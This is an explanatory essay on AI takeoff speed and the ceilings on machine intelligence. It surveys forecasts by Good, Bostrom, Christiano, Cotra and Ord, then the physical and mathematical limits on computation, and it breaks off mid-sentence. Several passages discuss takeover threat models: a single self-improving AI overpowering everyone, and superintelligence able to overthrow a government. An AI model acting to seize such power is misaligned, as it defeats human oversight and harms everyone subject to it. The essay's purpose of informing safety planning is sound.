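# Takeoff speed and the ultimate limits of intelligence in AI alignment planning

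## How high AI could go and how fast it could get there

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than they are. Anyone planning for it must consider how long the transition will take and what limits the laws of physics, the theorems of mathematics, and the available chips, algorithms and data place on AI's capability. The speed of the transition does not determine how high the limit is. Capability could reach a low limit within a month, or rise for centuries toward a high limit without ever reaching it.

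How capable AI could become and how quickly it could get there both matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some people find it reassuring that AI cannot become infinitely intelligent. Others reply that the limits are so far above human ability that only the pace of progress matters for decisions in the next few years.

### Good's argument and the ceilings above it

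The classic argument for expecting AI capabilities to climb comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

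In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good's argument implicitly assumes the process repeats, with each machine building a more capable successor. Repetition alone does not guarantee a large total gain. If each machine gained half as much as the one before it, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Good's argument therefore implies that machines would become more capable, but not how capable or by when.

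The process in which AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work to machines doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly taper off. In that wide sense it has already begun, since AI systems help write the code for their successors, but it may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

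A ceiling is the highest level of capability that a given limit allows, and AI faces several ceilings at very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game that was stacked against it. Lower ceilings come from physical limits on what a given stock of matter and energy can compute, such as Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit and Bremermann's maximum rate of processing. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of those limits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack what a system would need to learn certain skills. Ord adds that an intelligence explosion could stall even earlier because of a defect in the AI that started it. Good's argument gives no reason to think that an explosion would stop only at the highest ceiling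 or that its product would be omniscient, though people who discuss the subject sometimes assume the first and then reason as if the second were true.

The room for improvement is the distance from present systems to a stated ceiling, usually measured in effective compute. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Tom Davidson used this measure in a long report on takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips and finds a training method that needs a tenth of the operations has raised its effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A ceiling thirteen orders of magnitude up would be 10^13 times the present level.

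However, effective compute measures what goes into a system, and ability may not rise in proportion. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of system good at everything, because recent training has relied on tasks with checkable answers, which many tasks lack. Ability also has no agreed unit, so a claim that progress is speeding up or levelling off means little without a stated scale. For example, the same improvement in chess programs is roughly linear in Elo rating and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength.

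### Rival yardsticks for the speed of takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the same measure in a short analysis that year but counted months as fast and years as slow, so they would call a three-year takeoff slow rather than moderate.

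The start and end points of a takeoff are also loosely defined. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that people who expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as able as a person across the board) within a year or two often have a fairly mild version in mind. Starting the clock at a mild AGI makes the takeoff look longer. Davidson addressed this by measuring the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. This measures the growth of AI's capabilities, which Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates from the growth of its impact. Impact depends far more on whether anyone deploys the systems and on what else gets in the way.

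In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018), who then led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI, defined takeoff speed by AI's impact on world output. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years requires about 19%, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster world growth than any in history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build very powerful AI some years before incredibly powerful AI, and the earlier system to be already transforming the world. He thought the best counterargument was that chimpanzees have no economy to speak of, though their brains are not so different from human ones. He considered the comparison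 weak because evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies will tune every intermediate AI to be useful.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. If human output is one unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced about an eightieth of what people did, so the total was barely above one unit. With a little human growth, the total doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI went from a ninth of human output to three times human output in three years. Even without any sudden jump in capabilities, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than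 a year and 60% to one of less than five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away.

A takeoff can also happen without showing up in economic output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a very fast takeoff, told Christiano that growth would more likely stay at 5% a year until the moment everybody drops dead. In that scenario, there would be no four-year or one-year doubling of output to serve as a warning.

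Cotra's yardstick, from February 2026, is progress in physical technology. Take the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and the like over the past twenty years or so. Then suppose that in 2028 AI can do all of their intellectual work. How many years of progress, at the old pace, will each calendar year now bring? Cotra sets out three views:

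- On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research starts a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone speeds up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Within months it yields AI unfathomably beyond people. Physical technology hardly moves in the meantime, and then centuries' worth of it arrives in months, weeks or days.
- On the slow view the loop still feeds on itself, but it has to take in chip factories, power plants and the rest of the physical supply chain. Signs show up in the physical world before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.
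- On the view that Cotra ascribes to most sceptics there is no takeoff. Automated science speeds research up modestly, or only keeps it from slowing down.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had already used a similar measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They wrote of "a century in a decade", which is ten years of progress per year on Cotra's scale.

Measures of takeoff speed can disagree widely about the same future. Suppose that AI matches human researchers in January 2028 and that better software makes it vastly superhuman by June. Factories and laboratories take much longer to catch up, so world output grows by 20% a year for four years and doubles within a single year only in the late 2030s. By Bostrom's measure, takeoff lasts five months, which is moderate by his labels and fast by those of Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Christiano's test classifies it as slow. On Cotra's scale,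 the first half of 2028 looks like any other half-year, and the measured speed rises only afterwards. All these results are correct, but a finance ministry would have a decade to respond to the changes it deals with, compared with five months for a safety team inside the AI laboratory.

Christiano's forecasts show why the label needs care. In November 2026, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If such a superintelligence does arrive within that year, it will have come before the economic upheaval that Christiano in 2018 expected to come first.

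### How speed became a question of strategy

The dispute over takeoff speed was at first about who would be in charge. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two had carried on for years. Yudkowsky, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that a single AI in a single place could improve itself so quickly that it would overpower everyone else ("foom"). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected the gains to come from many firms trading with and copying one another, as in earlier economic growth. Hanson's scenario leaves time for laws, markets and rivals to affect the outcome, whereas in Yudkowsky's nearly everything depends on how one team designs one system.

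In a later paper on what he called intelligence explosion microeconomics, Yudkowsky turned Good's paragraph into a question about returns, or how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He described this as an open problem. As summarised in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's answer starts from an equation in which growth in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Effort should rise once AI joins in, and Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, which makes a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The equation is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the forecast that effort will rise relative to difficulty. *Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing.

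Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which takeoff speed people should want and what that implies for their work. They favoured slow takeoffs, mainly because more safety research would get done. Researchers who can see what advanced AI looks like can fit their work to it, which might make that work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, perhaps as widely as concern about climate change, and could lead to hundreds of times as much work as had been done before. A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up, so the outcome would not depend on whether a single system fails. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure, though, that a world of many rival systems is better overall.

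People who can influence takeoff speed should push for a slow takeoff, but technical safety researchers should prepare for a fast one, because so little other work will exist in that case. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of an extra hour of research is inversely proportional to the total done, and a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much research as a fast one. An hour's work today is then worth a hundred times more if takeoff is fast. Even someone who gives fast takeoff only a 5% chance would get about five times the expected value from preparing for it (0.05 × 100 against 0.95 × 1).

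The hundredfold figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that today's work is equally usable in both cases. It also leaves out the possibility that a fast takeoff is hopeless whatever anyone does. When a similar question came up in the discussion under the piece, the reply was that views about the problem's difficulty should shift the balance only modestly, since nobody has robust arguments about how hard it is. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety group Redwood Research, has since returned to what takeoff speed means for safety work.

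Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out an awkward consequence of this advice. Safety researchers had opposed AI modelled closely on the brain because it would be opaque and hard to control. But an opaque system may also be bad at improving itself, which would slow the takeoff, so perhaps safety researchers should prefer it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned that publicising the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage somebody to try it.

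In 2026 Cotra argued that most of the remaining disagreements about AI risk come down to speed, now that sceptics and worriers alike expect some form of AGI soon. For example, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, but it probably couldn't if AI sped up research only a little. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society each combine a direction with a speed and a scale, and that a person can accept the direction while doubting the rest. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the safety debate shouldn't depend on whether an explosion is near.

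### Changing one thing at a time

Most scenarios vary the ceiling on AI capability and the speed of takeoff together. The fast ones tend to end in vastly superhuman AI and the slow ones in something more modest, so it is hard to tell whether a recommendation depends on the ceiling or the speed. Planners can separate the two by changing one while holding the other fixed, and checking whether the best choice changes. This test suits three planning decisions: when oversight of AI systems has to be in place, whether to rely on iterative deployment (releasing systems in steps, so that developers can correct the faults of one before the next), and whether to count on a warning shot (a visible and limited AI failure that could prompt people to act before an irreversible one).

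Suppose a government needs two years to set up an inspectorate, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Growth lasts six years if the ceiling is six orders of magnitude above today's level, and thirteen years if it is thirteen orders above. In both cases, effective compute has grown a hundredfold by the time the inspectors start work, and the date by which the government should begin is the same. If effective compute instead grows tenfold a month and the ceiling is six orders of magnitude up, growth ends after six months, which is eighteen months before the inspectors start work.

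The example is too simple in assuming that growth runs at full speed until it hits the ceiling, because growth slows as the ceiling gets close. On the logistic curve, an S-shaped path that Ord offers as one model of this slowing, AI at a tenth of the ceiling still grows at 90% of its unhindered rate, so the slowing is slight until the last factor of ten. But if the ceiling were only one order of magnitude above present systems, growth would be nearly over before the inspectors arrived, and they would face a different job. Choices about how to live with AI after growth ends may also depend heavily on the ceiling, since intelligence explosions that stop at different items on Ord's list would leave machines of very different power.

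## What physics allows a computer to do

A computer is a physical object, so thermodynamics sets the least heat it can give off when it discards information, quantum mechanics sets the fastest rate at which it can change state, and relativity limits how quickly one part can send a signal to another. These limits hold for every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Each takes only a few lines to derive, but the derivations rest on assumptions that matter when people use the results to argue about AI.

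### The cost of erasing a bit

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject to the mathematician John von Neumann, who guessed in lectures in 1948 that every logical operation a computer performs must give off heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM found that only operations that lose information must do so.

Landauer's argument starts from the fact that the laws governing individual particles never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0 in both cases. The difference between the two cases must therefore survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules in and around the chip. Entropy, a measure of this disorder, equals Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of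 the number of states a system could be in. Erasure takes the memory from two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain it by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Cooling the chip lowers the figure but saves no energy overall. A refrigerator has to move the heat from the chip to its room-temperature surroundings, and even an ideal one releases the full room-temperature amount.

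Nobody could test the principle for fifty years because the heat involved is so small. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto made a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps. They erased the bit by forcing the particle into one trap, wherever it started. As they slowed the procedure, the average heat fell to Landauer's value and no further. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the same minimum with a different kind of trap.

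### Computing without erasing

Many logical operations lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output knows the input. AND does lose information, because it takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A gate invented by Tommaso Toffoli computes AND without this loss by keeping the inputs. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original three bits.

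A computer built from such gates still fills up with intermediate results, and clearing them would use up all the energy the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed how to avoid this. The machine runs the program, copies the answer into a blank register, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. The copying erases no information because the register is known to be blank. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, writes that any deterministic computation can run this way if it keeps a copy of its input, and that it need not take much more time or memory.

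Some critics have tried to show that a machine can lose information without releasing heat. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton described a program that follows one of two branches depending on a stored bit. Each branch is reversible by itself, both leave the bit in the same final state, and no step erases an unknown bit. Bennett replies that the two branches rejoin at the top of the program, where the machine must release heat because its state could have come from either branch. An ordinary program therefore releases heat wherever two branches meet, as well as wherever it deletes something.

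In the reversible computers that Bennett considers most realistic, the heat per step approaches zero only as the machine runs more and more slowly. Idealised machines that compute with colliding billiard balls would lose no energy at full speed, but they would need perfect isolation from outside disturbance. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test that supports the basic idea of reversible computing. Researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information, and lost much less energy than kT ln 2.

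Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, mentions superconducting circuits that run below Landauer's limit at four degrees above absolute zero, but they apparently fail to scale up. Conventional chips would gain little from reversible logic, since they lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Still, Landauer's limit caps computation per joule only for machines that erase bits, and this condition matters to anyone who uses the limit to estimate how much chips could improve or to argue that a fast takeoff is impossible.

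### Bremermann's speed limit and its repair

A machine that erased nothing would still have a maximum speed. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a limit that depends only on the machine's mass. A mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light. Bremermann assumed that a machine reads a bit by measuring energy, and took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring energy to an accuracy ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. If the machine divides all its energy into the smallest portions it can read in a given time, it can process at most mc²/h bits per second. That is about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10^47.

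Under the uncertainty principle for energy and time, a system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least πħ/2ΔE to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the original (ħ is h divided by 2π). In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calls it a fallacy to read the principle as a limit on how quickly energy can be measured, and he credits Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting that reading. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, report that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein also questioned how Bremermann had linked energy uncertainty to the noise in a communication channel.

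The correct reading does not by itself give a speed limit for a machine with a fixed supply of energy, because the spread in energy can be far larger than the average. For example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of holding a million units of energy, and otherwise none, has an average of one unit but a spread of about a thousand. The spread can be larger still, and the minimum time shrinks as the spread grows.

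In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit that depends on the average energy instead. Suppose a system has probability p_n of being found with energy E_n, counted from the lowest energy it can have, and let E be the average. In quantum mechanics each energy component of the state turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t the overlap between the present state and the starting state is

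S(t) = Σ p_n [cos(E_n t/ħ) − i sin(E_n t/ħ)].

The overlap starts at 1. It reaches 0 when a measurement could tell the two states apart with certainty. For every x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Using E_n t/ħ as x for each component, and averaging over the components, gives

Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ − (2/π) Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ).

When the overlap is zero, both sums are zero. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t is at least πħ/2E. A system with average energy E can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes a second.

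That maximum applies to flipping back and forth between two states. For a long series of distinct states, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum half as high, so each extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. The corrected limit for two states, 2E/πħ, equals 4E/h, which is only four times Bremermann's limit.

Later work has made the result more exact. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the limits set by energy spread and average energy, and some states meet both exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the average-energy limit. A state that gives every possible configuration some probability never reaches it, and thermal noise tends to produce such states.

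### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000, Lloyd used these results to calculate the limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its energy is mc², or 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and putting this into 2E/πħ gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because with N logic gates, each gets 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed.

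Entropy limits a computer's memory. A system that could be in any of W states can store log₂ W bits, which is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Calculating the exact maximum for a kilogram of matter in a litre would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd estimated it by treating all the energy as light trapped in the litre. The light would have a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, enough for 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

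Bekenstein's limit on storage applies whatever the contents are made of. As Deffner and Campbell state it, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, about six centimetres in radius, the limit is roughly 10^42 bits, eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate for the same machine. Only a black hole is known to reach the limit. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10^-27 metres and hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, because the limit shrinks with the radius.

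The speed of light affects what kind of work the machine can do. If it uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 10^19 times a second, while light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten-centimetre width. A bit therefore flips billions of times before a signal from it can reach the far side. The machine would suit problems that split into many nearly independent parts, but would be poor at those in which each step has to wait for the last. Compressing the machine would shorten the delay but leave less room for memory.

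Sending a bit quickly also takes energy. According to *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, the energy per bit times the delivery time must be at least Planck's constant, h. For delivery in one nanosecond, the minimum is 6.6 × 10^-25 joules, far below Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature, so the limit would matter only for much faster signals.

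Adding mass to a processor that does one thing at a time eventually stops making it faster. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, points out that Bremermann ignored the processor's size. Each step takes at least h/Mc² for a processor of mass M, and also at least as long as light takes to cross it. More mass shortens the first time, but a heavier processor must also be larger to avoid collapsing into a black hole, which lengthens the second. The shortest possible step is therefore about 10^-43 seconds, which limits a processor of any mass to about 10^43 steps a second. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second is higher because it is a total over an enormous number of bits working at once.

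Heat would also be a severe problem. The machine can compute without erasing anything, but it has to get rid of its errors. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong, based on how fast a hot surface of a hundred square centimetres can radiate errors away. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through the machine, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He concludes that it would have to run more slowly than the limit allows, and warns that ingenuity may never be enough to reach any of these limits.

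Lloyd's limit on speed for a given energy also assumes that each logical operation takes the machine to a fully distinguishable new state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) constructs a theoretical quantum computer for which this is false. Its clock holds a broad wave spread over many program steps at once. Blank steps at each end of the program ensure that no work has been done when the wave sets off and that all of it is done when the wave arrives. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is, so the number of steps per second for a given energy has no upper limit.

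Jordan does not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. Their speed is still limited if only so many quantum bits can fit in a given space and signals between them cannot travel faster than light. It was also unknown whether such a machine could work despite noise. But energy alone does not establish the figure of 5.4 × 10^50, which now needs an extra assumption.

### Ordinary matter and present chips

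A kilogram of ordinary solid matter is a more relevant comparison than a kilogram of plasma. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could in principle store a bit. Lloyd estimates that if the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the computer could do about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. At 10^12 bits per second, however, reading even 10^23 bits of its memory would take thousands of years.

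An AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10^15 floating-point operations a second on a kilowatt of power, and weighs about a kilogram with its circuit board. A floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers with many digits, while the physical limits are expressed in changes to single bits. Multiplying and adding two sixteen-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand elementary logical operations, so the chip performs about 10^18 of these a second.

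| One kilogram of | Logical operations a second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip and board | about 10^18 | about 10^12 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| Light trapped in one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

The chip is about 22 orders of magnitude below the estimate for ordinary matter and nearly 33 below the ultimate laptop. If the guess of a thousand logical operations is wrong by a factor of ten, each gap changes by only one order of magnitude.

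The comparison per joule is much closer. The chip performs about 10^15 logical operations per joule, while Landauer's minimum would allow 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. The gap is five or six orders of magnitude, or eight or nine if one mistakenly counts a floating-point operation as a single erasure. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the minimum. The speed limit of 3 × 10^33 operations a second per joule doesn't belong in either comparison, because it applies to energy that the machine holds and can reuse, whereas the chip loses its energy as heat.

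None of these figures measures useful thought. Lloyd applies his method to two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator and finds that they perform about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits, though he doesn't expect anyone to use them for ordinary computing tasks such as word processing. A limit on operations can also make a task look harder than it is. By Bremermann's rule, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 10^75 bits a second, so it would need at least 10^45 seconds to go through the roughly 10^120 possible sequences of moves in chess. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Yet chess programs on ordinary computers beat every human player, because they need to examine only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

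### The limits that engineers meet

Most of the obstacles that chip designers have run into arise far below these limits, and designers have got round several that looked fundamental. Markov reviewed these obstacles in 2014. For example, the wavelength of light limits how small a spot a lens can focus. By the usual formula, 193-nanometre lasers could not make features smaller than about 69 nanometres, but chip factories went on using them for the 14-nanometre generation of chips. They did this partly by distorting the pattern on the mask that the light shines through, so that the blurred image came out in the intended shape.

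Transistors began to leak current when an insulating layer inside them shrank to a few atoms thick. Designers raised the channel into a fin and wrapped the gate around it, which let them use a thicker layer. Heat was a harder problem. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry turned to putting several slower processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided among them.

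Markov finds one limit from basic physics reasonably tight. In 1988 David Fisher asked how much an unlimited number of processors could speed up a job that takes T steps on a single processor. In t steps, signals can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions the number of those processors grows as t³, and each can do at most t steps, so together they do at most about t⁴. The job therefore takes at least about the fourth root of T, or the cube root on a flat chip, where the number of processors within reach grows only as t². Ignoring constant factors, a job of 10^12 steps takes at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, so stacking circuits in three dimensions would help, but less than one might hope.

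Markov writes that other limits on practical computers are "hopelessly loose and can be ignored", and he counts the energy limits of Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd among them. As evidence, he reports that Lloyd's limits would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 years, while the chip industry's own forecast at the time was 10 to 20.

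Lloyd's preprint gives 250 years as the time needed to close the gap of about forty orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop. Physics determines the size of the gap, but the 250 years also depends on an assumed rate of progress. Forty orders of magnitude is about 133 doublings, which would take 266 years at two years each or 133 years at one year each. At a tenfold gain every month, closing the gap would take a little over three years.

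## What algorithmic complexity and computability rule out

Mathematics limits what any computer can do, even one with unlimited time and memory, whereas physical limits depend on how much matter and energy the computer has. For example, some problems have no method that solves every case, and no program can work out a fact about the world that its data leave open. These theorems are correct, but the several writers who use them to argue that AI cannot improve itself very far tend to need an extra assumption that doesn't hold for real AI systems.

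### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity (or algorithmic complexity) of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. The first million binary digits of π look random but also come from a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

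No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. Testing every shorter program doesn't solve the problem, because some run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones will stop. A compression program can show that a string is simple by shortening it, but a string it fails to shorten may still be simple.

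Gregory Chaitin applied the same reasoning to proofs. For any consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, there is a program that searches through all the proofs until it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program's length is fixed, apart from the few bits needed to write down L. If L is much larger than that length, the search can never succeed, because the program would have to print a string too complex for any program that short to print. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above L, but nobody can prove this about any particular string from those axioms.

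Under Chaitin's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove that generating any particular string takes a program longer than some limit, L. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models hold terabytes. So nobody can prove that generating a particular model's contents takes a program longer than a few thousand bits. The theorem restricts what people can prove about AI systems, but it doesn't stop the systems from becoming more capable.

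### Why a general predictor must be complex

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a simple program could learn to predict almost anything. His predictor reads a sequence one bit at a time and predicts each next bit. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

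For every predictor, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its guess. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n, and slightly more than n is enough. Such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Legg also adapted Chaitin's argument to show that once n exceeds around 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this ability. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

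The sequences that defeat simple predictors are extremely slow to compute, so the theorem is not a serious obstacle to AI in practice. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. A sequence can defeat this predictor only if every program that computes it needs at least 2^n steps for infinitely many values of n. At the 300th bit, 2^n steps would take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer about 4 × 10^39 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, so no physical process could keep producing such a sequence.

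The short predictor is impractically slow because it has to try every program of up to n bits before guessing the next bit. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. A very general predictor must therefore be long or slow, and AI companies have chosen to build long ones.

### AIXI and the maximum of intelligence

Legg's theorem does not apply to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because no computer can run it. The predictor weights every program that could have produced the data so far by 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts by weighted vote. Marcus Hutter extended it into an ideal agent called AIXI, which chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under the same weighting.

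*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Legg. An agent's score, between zero and one, is its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence in this sense has a maximum, which real machines can approach but never reach.

Hutter illustrates the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a program could easily learn to play perfectly, and nothing could be more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could search every line of play, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching it. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum, though he can't rule it out. He adds that even a small remaining gap could matter a great deal,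 because a tiny advantage in score might decide which agent survives.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compared actual language models with this kind of ideal. A predictor that gives some rule a tenth of the weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind that rule. Each bit behind means that the predictor gave the actual outcome half as much probability. Zenil and colleagues had 26 models, with up to 35 billion parameters, predict digits produced by small programs, and compared them with a simple rule based on how often each digit had already appeared. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, so it gave the actual digits about a hundred billion times less probability than the rule did. These models were small by 2026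 standards, and predicting digits is a narrow test, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much more capable AI could become.

### Can a sealed program improve itself?

Suppose a program runs without any input or random numbers and writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on. The instruction "run the first program for n generations and print the result" completely describes the nth version, so that version's algorithmic complexity can exceed the first program's only by a small constant plus the bits needed to write down n. A million takes 20 bits to write, so a million generations add only a few dozen bits. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, credits Matt Mahoney with a proof that the complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and takes it to mean that such a program could gain very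 little knowledge.

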